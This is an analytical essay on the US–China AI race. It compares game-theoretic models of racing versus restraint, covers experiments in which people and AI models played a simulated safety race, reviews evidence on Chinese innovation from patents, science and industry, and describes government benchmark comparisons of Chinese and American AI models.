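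The United States and China are close at the frontier of AI, and each can test the other's released models. Under the 2013 assumptions, this is dangerous. It is much less dangerous if a lead of a few months makes little difference, so the dispute over decisive strategic advantage matters for safety as well as for power.

### When the second country's payoff changes the game

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build a model centred on the payoff for coming second. Two countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI first. The first country gets *A*, and the second gets *B* from adopting the first's technology. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If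 only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c* to reflect the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* if it does the same, and (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* if it accelerates. Accelerating is therefore better by

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

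Accelerating raises a country's chance of getting the first prize (*A*) instead of the second (*B*) by 0.5 − *x*. If the rival accelerates, both countries pay the cost *c* in any case, so accelerating is better by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) as long as *A* is larger than *B*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*. When it is below *c*, the game is a stag hunt, which the RAND researchers call a coordination game.

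The table shows what one country can expect when *A* = 10, *x* = 0.3 and *c* = 1.

| | *B* = 2 | *B* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 8 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 7 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 3.4 | 6.2 |

The technology is equally dangerous in both columns. When the second country gets 2, speed is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, more than the cost of 1, so both countries race. When it gets 6, speed is worth only 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, and a country that trusts its rival does better by holding back. The game changes at *B* = 5.

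Restraint still requires trust in a stag hunt. In the model, accelerating gains a country (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) whatever the rival does, but loses it *c* only if the rival is holding back. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, restraint is the better choice once *q* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. At *B* = 6, a country has to be more than 80% sure that its rival will hold back, while at *B* = 9 the threshold is only 20%. At *B* = 2 the threshold is 160%, which no probability can reach, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma and trust cannot solve it. Calling the race a "coordination game" can therefore sound too hopeful, because two governments with a long history of suspicion may never be 80% sure of each other.

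With *B* still at 2, the game also becomes a stag hunt if both governments come to see the cost of acceleration as 2 instead of 1, or if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first to 60% instead of 70%.

Abraham and colleagues list several assumptions that could change the result if they are wrong. A country in second place might gain more than the leader, for example by learning from the leader's mistakes, and then neither country would want to hurry. They also assume that one racer creates as much danger as two. If a second racer added enough danger, a country would have a reason to hold back even if its rival was already racing.

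### What if the countries can change their minds?

Governments can change their pace over time, so the RAND researchers add a version with many rounds. In each round, AGI does not arrive with probability *p*, in which case both countries collect an interim return from ordinary progress, such as better products. This return is *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline, *D* for each if both accelerate, and *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

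If each country fixes its pace in advance, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with *B* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, the left side is 0.07, so restraint is stable only if the steady course yields at least 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. That seems unlikely, since a faster developer usually has better products to sell. If *F* is larger than *C*, interim returns make the dilemma worse.

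Restraint can survive if countries can respond to each other, even though each round by itself is a prisoner's dilemma. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, both countries keep to the baseline, but if either accelerates, both do so from then on. Suppose *C* is 0.5, *D* is 0.4 and *F* is 0.6. With *p* = 0.9, countries collect the interim return nine times on average before AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then worth 6 + 9 × 0.5 = 10.5 to each country. Accelerating alone against a rival that never responds is worth 6.6 + 9 × 0.6 = 12, so a country would do it. Against a rival with a grim trigger, the same move is worth only about 8.9, less than mutual restraint, because the advantage lasts for a single round and mutual racing follows.

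The threat works only if each country can verify what the other is doing and has time to respond. If AGI has a 70% chance of arriving in any given round instead of 10%, breaking the agreement is worth more than keeping it (about 6.4 versus 6.2). Rapid acceleration in AI research would have this effect, because a country that cheated could reach AGI before its rival could respond. Restraint also fails if both sides know which round will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by racing in that round, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

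### The case for a stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that people who believe in a winner-take-all race should see it as a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma". For the sake of argument, they accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments put survival first. They then point to two familiar dangers. The rival could strike first, and the developer could lose control of the system, which would be worse if the system could overpower any army. They add that the few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own government, so an American victory might end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

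If racing is this dangerous, a government should want to hold back as long as its rival does too. In their description of the game, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when 10*q* exceeds 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above one ninth, or about 11%. They conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

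Another of their examples shows how a government that fears superintelligence might still build it. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States stops, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would stop only if something, such as an agreement it trusted, reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%.

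This is a good argument against the strongest version of the case for racing because it uses that version's own assumptions. It is weaker against a government that expects AI to bring a large but not overwhelming advantage. Such a government sees less to gain from winning, but also has less reason to fear a first strike or a coup. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, and recognise that most American policymakers want the latter.

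A simpler calculation shows how small a risk of disaster can be enough to make restraint rational. Let each country either build superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nobody builds it and both get 0. A country that builds causes a disaster with probability *d*, which costs everyone *D*. Otherwise it gains *W* and its rival loses *L*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first. A country whose rival has paused can expect (1 − *d*)*W* − *dD* from building, which is less than 0 when

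*d* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, pausing makes sense only if the risk of disaster exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, because building is still the best reply to a rival that builds. Below it, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, at least if losing is as bad as winning is good.

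The loser's payoff, *L*, does not appear in this threshold, although *B* was decisive in the RAND model. In RAND's model, when both countries hold back, one of them still builds AGI, but at a safer pace. Each then has a 50% chance of coming second, so its choice depends on how bad second place is. In this model, both countries pause, so neither comes second. A country that breaks the pause faces no competitor, so it compares the prospect of winning or disaster with the status quo.

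The loser's payoff still affects how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before it should pause too. Let *W* = 1, *D* = 9 and *d* = 20%, which is well above the threshold. If the loser's payoff is −1, a country should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If the payoff is −5, it has to be more than 71% sure. Fear of a Chinese or American victory therefore does not prove that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the good equilibrium of a stag hunt harder to reach.

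### When one country is ahead

The models so far treat the two countries as equals or leave their positions to chance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one country a head start in a race to superintelligence. Each country chooses either a moratorium with full precautions or a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, how much better winning is than losing, how uncertain the technology is, and how harmful a catastrophe would be, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win.

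One analysis finds four possible worlds. In "Preemption", both countries race. In "Trust", which is a stag hunt, each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Safe Harmony", each pauses without needing assurance that the other will. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their first map covers two equally capable countries in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty. By their formulas, the countries are in Preemption if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, in Trust between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. If one country is instead ahead by 0.2, on a scale where racing adds 0.15 to a country's strength, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good, only the laggard races. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and does not want to risk a catastrophe. The laggard races because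 doing so raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Subversion is the most interesting of the four for American policy because it suggests that a careful leader cannot assume others will follow its example. It also suggests that a larger American lead might not by itself make the race safe.

The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, however, because in the formulas a country that pauses can still win, and even when both pause, one of them ends up with a safe superintelligence. The moratorium is therefore closer to RAND's baseline pace than to a real stop. That is why the loser's payoff matters again. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning instead of nothing, the boundary between Preemption and Trust falls from 1.6 to 0.8.

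The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In those surveys, 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. If the risk were 5%, the boundary for equal countries in a winner-take-all race would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

They argue that fear of losing control is growing, so a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people think. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, open letters from scientists and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where 28 countries signed a declaration. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The evidence shows growing public concern, but it shows much less about how Chinese or American leaders weigh catastrophe against defeat, which the model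 depends on.

### How people and AI models play the game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people respond to these incentives as the models assume. The researchers recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. A player also earned 2.4 points for playing Unsafe against Safe, 2 when both played Unsafe, 1 when both played Safe and 0.6 for playing Safe against Unsafe.

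The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if the winner had played Unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower if they had played it less often.

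The 340 people who finished played Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no significant difference. They also measured each person's taste for risk beforehand with a choice of gambles, and it did not predict Unsafe play.

The payoffs make these figures more surprising. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. The 10% group hardly faced a dilemma, because both players did slightly better by racing. In the 90% group, a player who had to stick to one choice throughout should have picked Safe if there was even a 3% chance that the other player would do the same. Players could mix their choices, though, and an occasional Unsafe move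 was a sensible way to get ahead. That explains some of the Unsafe play at high risk, but probably not a rate of 56%.

The opponent's previous move was a better predictor of a player's choice. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. This pattern is consistent with both a stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which people often copy their opponent's last move.

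The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original hypotheses had failed, and they say the patterns do not establish cause and effect. In the type of analysis they had planned, even the effect of the opponent's last move fell just short of significance.

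The experiment also leaves out shared harm, which makes AI different in most of the models. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas RAND's *c* falls on both countries. The players had only a few pounds at stake, no advisers, and no way to talk to each other. For these reasons, the percentages are not a forecast of what Washington or Beijing would do.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven AI models, each playing against a copy of itself. The models differed far more than the human groups did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three Google models. The human average was 56%. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, a pattern that fit the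 game's payoffs much better than the humans' choices did.

Some of these models may not be cautious by nature. When the researchers told a model to play as a bold executive instead of a cautious one, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In a test of whether it understood the game, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. The sensitivity to instructions is probably the most useful result for governments that might one day ask AI systems for strategic advice.

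### One government, one estimate of the risk, two players

The models of states all treat each country as one player with one set of interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. But several American companies are racing one another, and each may fear a domestic competitor more than a Chinese one. In the 2013 model, going from two bitter rivals to five raised the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore leave much of the pressure to race in place unless each government also restrained its own companies. Leaders also have personal interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces elections every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer result under a successor.

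The models also assume that both sides know the risks and agree about them. In the RAND example, speed is worth 1.6 when *B* = 2. If the American government puts the harm from acceleration at 1 and the Chinese government puts it at 2, the United States will accelerate whatever China does. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it can predict this, so it accelerates too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. Better evidence about the dangers could change the game, provided that it convinces both governments and each knows the other is convinced.

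For now, the probability of disaster, its severity and the value of winning can only be guessed, and plausible guesses fall on both sides of every threshold above. For example, a government that puts the risk at 2% and considers a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good is in a prisoner's dilemma, but if it put the risk at 15% instead, it would be in a stag hunt.

Finally, most of these games have only two players. This assumption matters most for a full pause, because the case for one assumes that nobody will build superintelligence if the United States and China both stop. If a third country or a company beyond their control could still build it, each would have to consider, as in RAND's model, how bad it would be to come second.

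## Has Chinese innovation moved beyond imitation?

In most of these games, much depends on what the country in second place gets, which depends partly on what it can do for itself. A country that can only copy will always trail the leader, but one that can invent may lead in some technologies while trailing in others, so its rival can learn from it too. According to ITIF's *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* (2024), a report from a Washington think tank, the United States could probably stay ahead of a China that mainly copied, however quickly, by innovating fast enough. That argument fails if China can also develop technologies that are new to the world.

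### The case that China could only copy

In the early 2010s many Western observers thought China could not move beyond imitation. The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa (2013) acknowledged that China produced more than a million engineering graduates a year and had laboratories as good as the world's best, but concluded that "the innovation is not happening". The Diplomat's *Why China Can't Innovate* (2014) blamed the political system. It argued that the state, which supplied much of the research money, wanted quick returns, and that people who took risks and failed faced severe consequences. The article treated Chinese theft of Western designs as an admission that China's own research had not produced results, and it predicted that the country would produce few world-class innovative companies.

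Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* gives an example of this control from Chinese engineering societies, where Communist Party members held 30% to 40% of the board seats. One member could end a rambling discussion by saying, "The Party would not be interested." The idea under discussion was largely impractical, but the commentary argues that Western societies tolerate such conversations because a few of them produce something useful.

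Sceptics also distrusted China's patent figures. Rice Business' *A New Way To Interpret China's Patent Boom* explains that the government subsidised patents and set targets for them, so firms and local officials had reason to file even if they had invented little. The research that Scott Kennedy (2026) reviews in *The Power of Innovation*, for the think tank CSIS, often found Chinese industry better at improving and combining existing technologies than at making original breakthroughs in basic technologies.

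The imitation thesis held that China copied rather than innovated, and that its system would keep it that way. The first claim was fair at the time. As late as 2015, Chinese companies earned only about $1.1 billion from licensing their intellectual property abroad, while American institutions earned $111.2 billion. But the prediction that this would continue was always less secure. Kennedy argues that, historically, political freedom has been neither necessary nor sufficient for innovation, and he reports that few people still believe China cannot innovate. The disagreement now is about whether its success will spread to every industry.

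Four kinds of evidence would count against the imitation thesis: Chinese work that is new to the world and not just to China, ideas that come from Chinese sources, inventions that make money, and foreigners who use those inventions. The kind of innovation a country is good at also matters. A new battery design is an invention. Making the same battery with less material or fewer defects is a process improvement, and going from a thousand batteries a day to a million is scaling up. A country could lead the world in process improvement and scaling up and still get its inventions from abroad.

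### Are Chinese patents getting better or worse?

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for a public description of the invention. The number of patents is a poor measure of innovation when the state rewards filing, so researchers have started using software to analyse the descriptions.

*The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2025) studied all applications for invention patents in China from 1985 to 2019. It used a language model to turn each patent's summary into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates, so that patents with similar meanings lie close together. By this method, "electric vehicle" has a similarity of 0.93 to "automobile" and 0.90 to "horse carriage", whereas a keyword count would show only that the three terms differ.

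The average position of a field's patents moves over time as inventors turn to new problems. Boeing and colleagues work out which patents best account for the movement. Leaving out some terms, their model is

next position = *ρ* × current position + the sum of (*p* × position) over all new patents + error.

Here *ρ* is the influence of the field's past, and *p* is the importance of each individual patent. A patent scores highly if the field later moves towards it and other patents do not explain the move as well. The full model also allows for the influence of related fields and of American patents. The scores seem to capture something useful. Between 1998 and 2007, each extra patent in the top 2% for importance was associated with 0.4% higher productivity at the firm that held it, nearly three times the figure for a patent in the top 2% for citations.

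By this measure, Chinese patenting has become less innovative, because fields now move more slowly. Fields are also more crowded, with the average patent sharing its field and year with about 100 others in 2005 and about 700 in 2019. Patenting has become narrower too, with ideas from related fields counting for less. The number of breakthrough patents, those with the highest scores of the whole period, kept rising, but its growth slowed from 15–20% a year around 2000 to a third or a quarter of that rate by the end of the period.

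The Chinese decline doesn't necessarily support the sceptics, because Boeing and colleagues found similar trends in American patents. China's score for innovativeness in 2010 was about the same as America's in the mid-1990s. Catching up could even explain part of the Chinese decline. A field that is absorbing foreign ideas moves quickly, even if it adds nothing new to the world, and slows down when there is less left to absorb.

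The finding also depends on the formula for importance. In a 2024 version of the paper, Boeing and colleagues used a simpler score, a patent's similarity to patents from the next three years minus its similarity to patents from the previous three. By this score, average importance fell from 2000 to 2010 but rose afterwards.

*Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2026) is more positive about Chinese patents. It uses almost 14 million patent publications and concentrates on technologies that the Pentagon considers critical, such as AI, biotechnology and hypersonic missiles. It finds that the boom in Chinese patents on these technologies had not lowered their quality relative to American patents, on four measures based on the patents' text.

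*Sputnik Moments* (2025), a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, describes three such measures. One counts patents that contain pairs of words typical of disruptive technologies. Another compares each patent's wording with that of earlier and later patents, and treats the top tenth in each country as breakthroughs. The third ranks Chinese and American patents together in one pool.

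*Forget DeepSeek. China's real 'Sputnik moment' is happening on campus* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the share of Chinese critical-technology patents containing disruptive wording rose from under 2% in the early 1990s to 16% in 2022, close to the American share of about 20%. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026) reports that Chinese patents also gained on American ones in textual importance in almost all the critical technologies between 2006 and 2021.

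The two teams asked different questions of different patents:

| | Boeing and colleagues | Lerner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Applications in all fields | Publications in 14 critical technologies |
| Period | 1985 to 2019 | Early 1990s to 2022 for disruptive wording, 2006 to 2021 for textual importance |
| Yardstick | Influence on the later direction of Chinese patenting | Wording, compared with American patents |
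| Result | Less innovative and narrower, with slower growth in breakthroughs | No decline in quality relative to American patents |

Both results can be true. Suppose Chinese patents score 8 for quality and American patents score 16, and ten years later the Chinese score is 7 and the American score is 8. Chinese quality has fallen, but it has risen from half the American level to seven-eighths of it. The choice of technologies also matters. Boeing and colleagues found that health, chemistry and electricity were more active fields than mining or printing, and the Pentagon's list does not include printing.

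The comparison with American patents is the more useful one for judging competition. But inventors who quickly follow others' work also pick up new vocabulary quickly, so modern wording is better evidence that Chinese inventors work on the latest problems than that they solved them first.

### Where the ideas come from

Boeing and colleagues measure China's reliance on its own knowledge by comparing each Chinese patent's importance with that of American patents in the same field, taken together. From 1985 to 2000, about 30% of Chinese patents ranked as more important. This share rose to just under 60% by 2010 and stayed near that level until 2019. It rose in all 22 technology groups they examined, from paper to nuclear physics.

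The 60% figure means that in a field with ten Chinese patents, six of them each influenced later Chinese work more than American knowledge did, not that 60% of the ideas in Chinese patents are Chinese. The figure is good evidence that Chinese inventors now build on one another's work. But the share stopped rising in 2010, which does not suggest steady progress towards independence from foreign ideas.

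Another theory is that China depends on engineers who learned their trade in the United States. Lerner and colleagues found that fewer than one in ten Chinese critical-technology patents involved an inventor with American experience or training. In the earlier slides, only 1.4% of breakthrough patents had an inventor who had worked for one of the large, innovative American companies they tracked, the same share as for other patents. The team traced careers through online profiles, which were available for inventors on about 65% of critical-technology patents. If the team counted inventors without profiles as having no American experience, and those inventors resembled the rest, a reported share of 10% would mean a true share of about 15%, which is still low.

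The evidence from Lerner and colleagues rules out only one way foreign knowledge could have reached Chinese inventors, the movement of people. They accept that these inventors may have continued to learn from Western publications, business partners or espionage.

American restrictions may have encouraged Chinese firms to do more of their own research. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. It compares goods covered by the rule with similar goods that narrowly missed being covered. Firms affected by the rule imported much less of the restricted goods, raised their R&D spending by 49.1% and increased their patenting by 41.3%. Some of this research probably recreated products the firms could no longer buy, which would make it new to China but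 not to the world.

Dependence on American ideas is easiest to see in AI. Neither country's patent office officially labels AI patents, so Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to recognise them from hand-labelled examples. The model finds 91% of the AI patents in a test set, and 97% of the patents it picks out are about AI. The corresponding figures for the US patent office's own software are 37.5% and 40.5%.

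SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, a research summary from a Stanford University centre, reports that China granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023 and the United States granted 48,197, a ratio of 3.8 to one. But AI made up about 20–21% of all patents in both countries, so China's lead in AI patents comes from its lead in patents overall rather than a special emphasis on AI.

Chinese AI inventors cite American patents far more often than American inventors cite Chinese ones, and more often than Chinese inventors in other fields do. Fang and colleagues found little sign that the two countries are becoming less connected in AI, and cross-border citations have grown since 2005. American inventors also use Chinese patents, but more often outside the core areas of AI than within them.

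The imbalance in patent citations suggests that until 2023 AI know-how flowed mainly from the United States to China. Citations are not evidence of copying, since every inventor builds on earlier work. Patents are also an incomplete record, because AI companies publish some methods freely and keep others secret.

### What the inventions are worth

Fang and colleagues estimate a patent's value from how far the company's share price moves when it receives the patent, after subtracting the movement of the market as a whole. Investors in both the US and China react more strongly to AI patents than to other patents, especially in machine learning and language processing. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies file AI patents only to collect subsidies.

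But the premium compares AI patents with other patents in the same country, so it does not show that a Chinese AI patent is as valuable as an American one. Fang and colleagues put the overall value of patents higher in the United States. The premium also covers only companies with traded shares. SCCEI's summary extends it to universities, but universities have no share price, so Fang and colleagues use citations for them instead. They find that private Chinese firms are more likely to cite patents from universities, research institutes and state-owned companies than from other private firms. In the United States, most citations of university patents come from other academics.

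Universities filed 27% of Chinese critical-technology patents, compared with 3.3% in the United States, according to Ostertag. Dan Wang, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese universities turn few of their patents into products and file few of them abroad. About a quarter of China's critical-technology patents may therefore earn very little. These patents can still be useful to other inventors, so Wang's point does not contradict the citation evidence.

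Foreign use of Chinese inventions is growing from a low base. Kennedy reports that China's income from licensing abroad rose from $1.1 billion in 2015 to $10.1 billion in 2024. In 2024 China paid $45.8 billion to use foreign inventions, so it earned about 22 cents for every dollar it spent. The United States earned $169.5 billion that year.

Haiyang Li and Zhijing Zhu, whose research Rice Business summarises, assessed Chinese innovation using more than five million patents granted in the United States from 1983 to 2017, since an applicant who takes the trouble to patent abroad probably has something valuable. They gave more weight to patents with many citations, filings in several countries and broad influence, and compared each Chinese industry with the same industry worldwide. China was clearly catching up in only two of 22 manufacturing sectors, electronics and electrical equipment. In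 motor vehicles, it was falling further behind.

The result for cars shows a limit of the method. Chinese companies now lead the world in electric vehicles, but they sell hardly any cars in the United States, so they have little reason to patent there. The data also end in 2017 and do not separate electric cars from the rest of the industry. The test filters out worthless patents well, but it misses valuable ones that Chinese firms never filed in the United States.

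### Following trends and starting them

Scientific papers provide a check that does not depend on patent subsidies. In 2017, Chinese scientists overtook Americans in the number of papers published, and Kennedy reports that by 2022 they also led in the share of the most-cited papers. Citations are an imperfect guide, partly because researchers cite work in fields that are already popular.

In *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026), Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues distinguish two ways of leading science, using tens of millions of papers published since 1990. To measure "emergence", they mapped scientific concepts, looked for areas where ideas were converging and publication was accelerating, and credited the countries whose scientists were closest to the centre of each area. To measure "prescience", they looked for papers whose combination of ideas was very unlikely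 at the time but later became routine.

China took the lead in emerging research areas about a decade ago, before it published the most papers. Its scientists appear in nearly three times as many of these areas as American scientists do, with about four times as many people in each. A country that only copied finished work could not do this, because spotting a promising area early and moving thousands of researchers into it takes judgement as well as money.

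China has the largest share of papers with prescient combinations of keywords, partly because it publishes so many papers, but its rate per paper is somewhat lower than that of Western countries. The gap is much larger for papers that draw on an unusual mix of disciplines, where the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe lead. The pattern also holds in AI, biotechnology, energy and semiconductors.

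This is probably the strongest remaining version of the imitation thesis. China may be less likely to start a new line of research, even though it is excellent at developing one. Yet prestige could explain some of the difference. Lockhart and colleagues point out that an unusual idea may catch on more easily when it comes from a famous university, so a paper that would have started a trend if it came from Harvard might have been ignored if it came from a provincial Chinese institute.

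### Medicines, cars and pen tips

The drug industry is a hard test for China because it depends on original research and strong patents. Twenty years ago Chinese drug companies had a reputation for poor standards and scandals, and state price controls kept profits low. Kennedy attributes the industry's improvement since then to reforms that sped up approvals, strengthened patents, punished fraud in clinical trials and opened the industry to private and foreign firms.

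In 2024, more than 1,250 new drugs entered development in China, compared with about 1,440 in the United States. China had 20 of the top 50 developers of innovative drugs that year, up from five in 2020. Most drugs that enter development never reach patients, so these figures are better evidence of original research than of successful medicines. Kennedy also found that most founders of China's leading drug companies had studied in the West and worked for a large pharmaceutical company. This differs from Lerner's patent findings, and a small number of returning scientists may matter more than their share of patents suggests.

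China is further ahead in electric cars. BYD, the world's largest maker of electric vehicles, has a distinctive "blade" battery that gives a range of 500 to 600 kilometres and is less likely to catch fire than the main rival type. Kennedy also credits the company with new designs for motors and brakes. The industry's strength comes as much from process improvement and scale as from invention. Chinese government subsidies helped too, so a large market share alone doesn't show how inventive the industry is.

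China has had less success with ballpoint pen tips. It makes billions of pens a year, but in 2015 its premier complained that it still had to import the tips from Switzerland and Japan. The government gave producers over $20 million to develop their own, and two years later a state-owned steel company announced that it had mastered the process. But knowing how to make a precise part didn't ensure that China could make billions of them that customers would buy. In 2023 imports were still growing, and most Chinese pen makers were still using foreign tips.

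China is normally good at mass production, so its failure with pen tips is unusual, but Kennedy finds larger failures in commercial aircraft and advanced semiconductors. All these industries had government backing, so money alone does not explain the different results. The drug industry had private firms, foreign partners and staff with experience abroad, whereas China's main aircraft maker is a state-owned company closely tied to the Party. Kennedy expects these differences to last, a more cautious view than ITIF's warning about advanced industries in general.

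### More research money, little extra growth

China's R&D spending reached $1.03 trillion in 2024, according to Osmonbekov, passing the American total of $1.01 trillion for the first time. What China gets for the money is less clear, but ITIF's *China Isn't Just Spending More on Innovation—It's Getting Better at Innovation* argues that it now goes further. In high-tech industries, Chinese firms filed 972 patent applications per 10,000 research staff in 2005 and 3,210 in 2024. Per 100 million yuan of R&D spending, they filed 46 in 2005 and 62 in 2024.

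Applications per researcher more than tripled, but applications per yuan rose only 35%. The figures imply that spending per researcher grew from about 210,000 yuan to about 520,000, so most of the apparent gain in efficiency came from giving each researcher more money. The calculation also treats every application as equally valuable, an assumption that critics of Chinese patent targets dispute.

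Productivity figures are less encouraging. Total factor productivity measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, so it should rise if new technology is making firms more efficient. Kennedy finds that it is no longer a significant source of Chinese growth, despite the rapid increase in research.

One reason is that much of the money goes to less productive firms. Banks and officials favour state-owned companies, and local governments protect businesses in their own area, even weak ones. Suppose a private firm can turn 100 yuan of research into 30 yuan of extra output a year, while a state-owned firm can turn it into only 10. Giving the money to the state-owned firm loses two-thirds of the possible gain, even though recorded R&D spending is the same. Weak firms also stay in business too long, and whole industries end up producing more than they can sell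 at a profit.

Chinese firms could be inventive despite low productivity growth, because debt and excess factories can hide the benefits of good research. Even if 40% of China's R&D spending achieved nothing, more than $600 billion a year would remain. That is enough to reach the technological frontier in many industries, even if the economy as a whole gets a poor return.

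## How far behind are Chinese AI models, and how original are they?

AI is one of the few industries where outsiders can directly measure how far behind a country is, because they can give Chinese and American models the same tests. They usually express the gap as the number of months since the leader reached the follower's present level. Estimates for 2026 range from about one to eight months, mostly because they rely on different tests.

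### Turning test scores into months

The American government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested by April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, in five fields. It then combined the results with a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

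1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best match which tasks each model solved. It reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

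CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting each country's best models by release date and finding when the American frontier was at the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in August 2025. Random error could shift this estimate by only about two weeks, because the margin on DeepSeek's score was 28 points either way and the American frontier had been rising by nearly 60 points a month.

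The choice of tests matters far more. DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months, and CAISI notes that the results DeepSeek published would make V4 about as good as models only two months older. These are CAISI's scores, with the weight that each test gets when every field counts equally:

| Test | Weight | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 20% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
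| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 20% | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics competitions | 20% | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |

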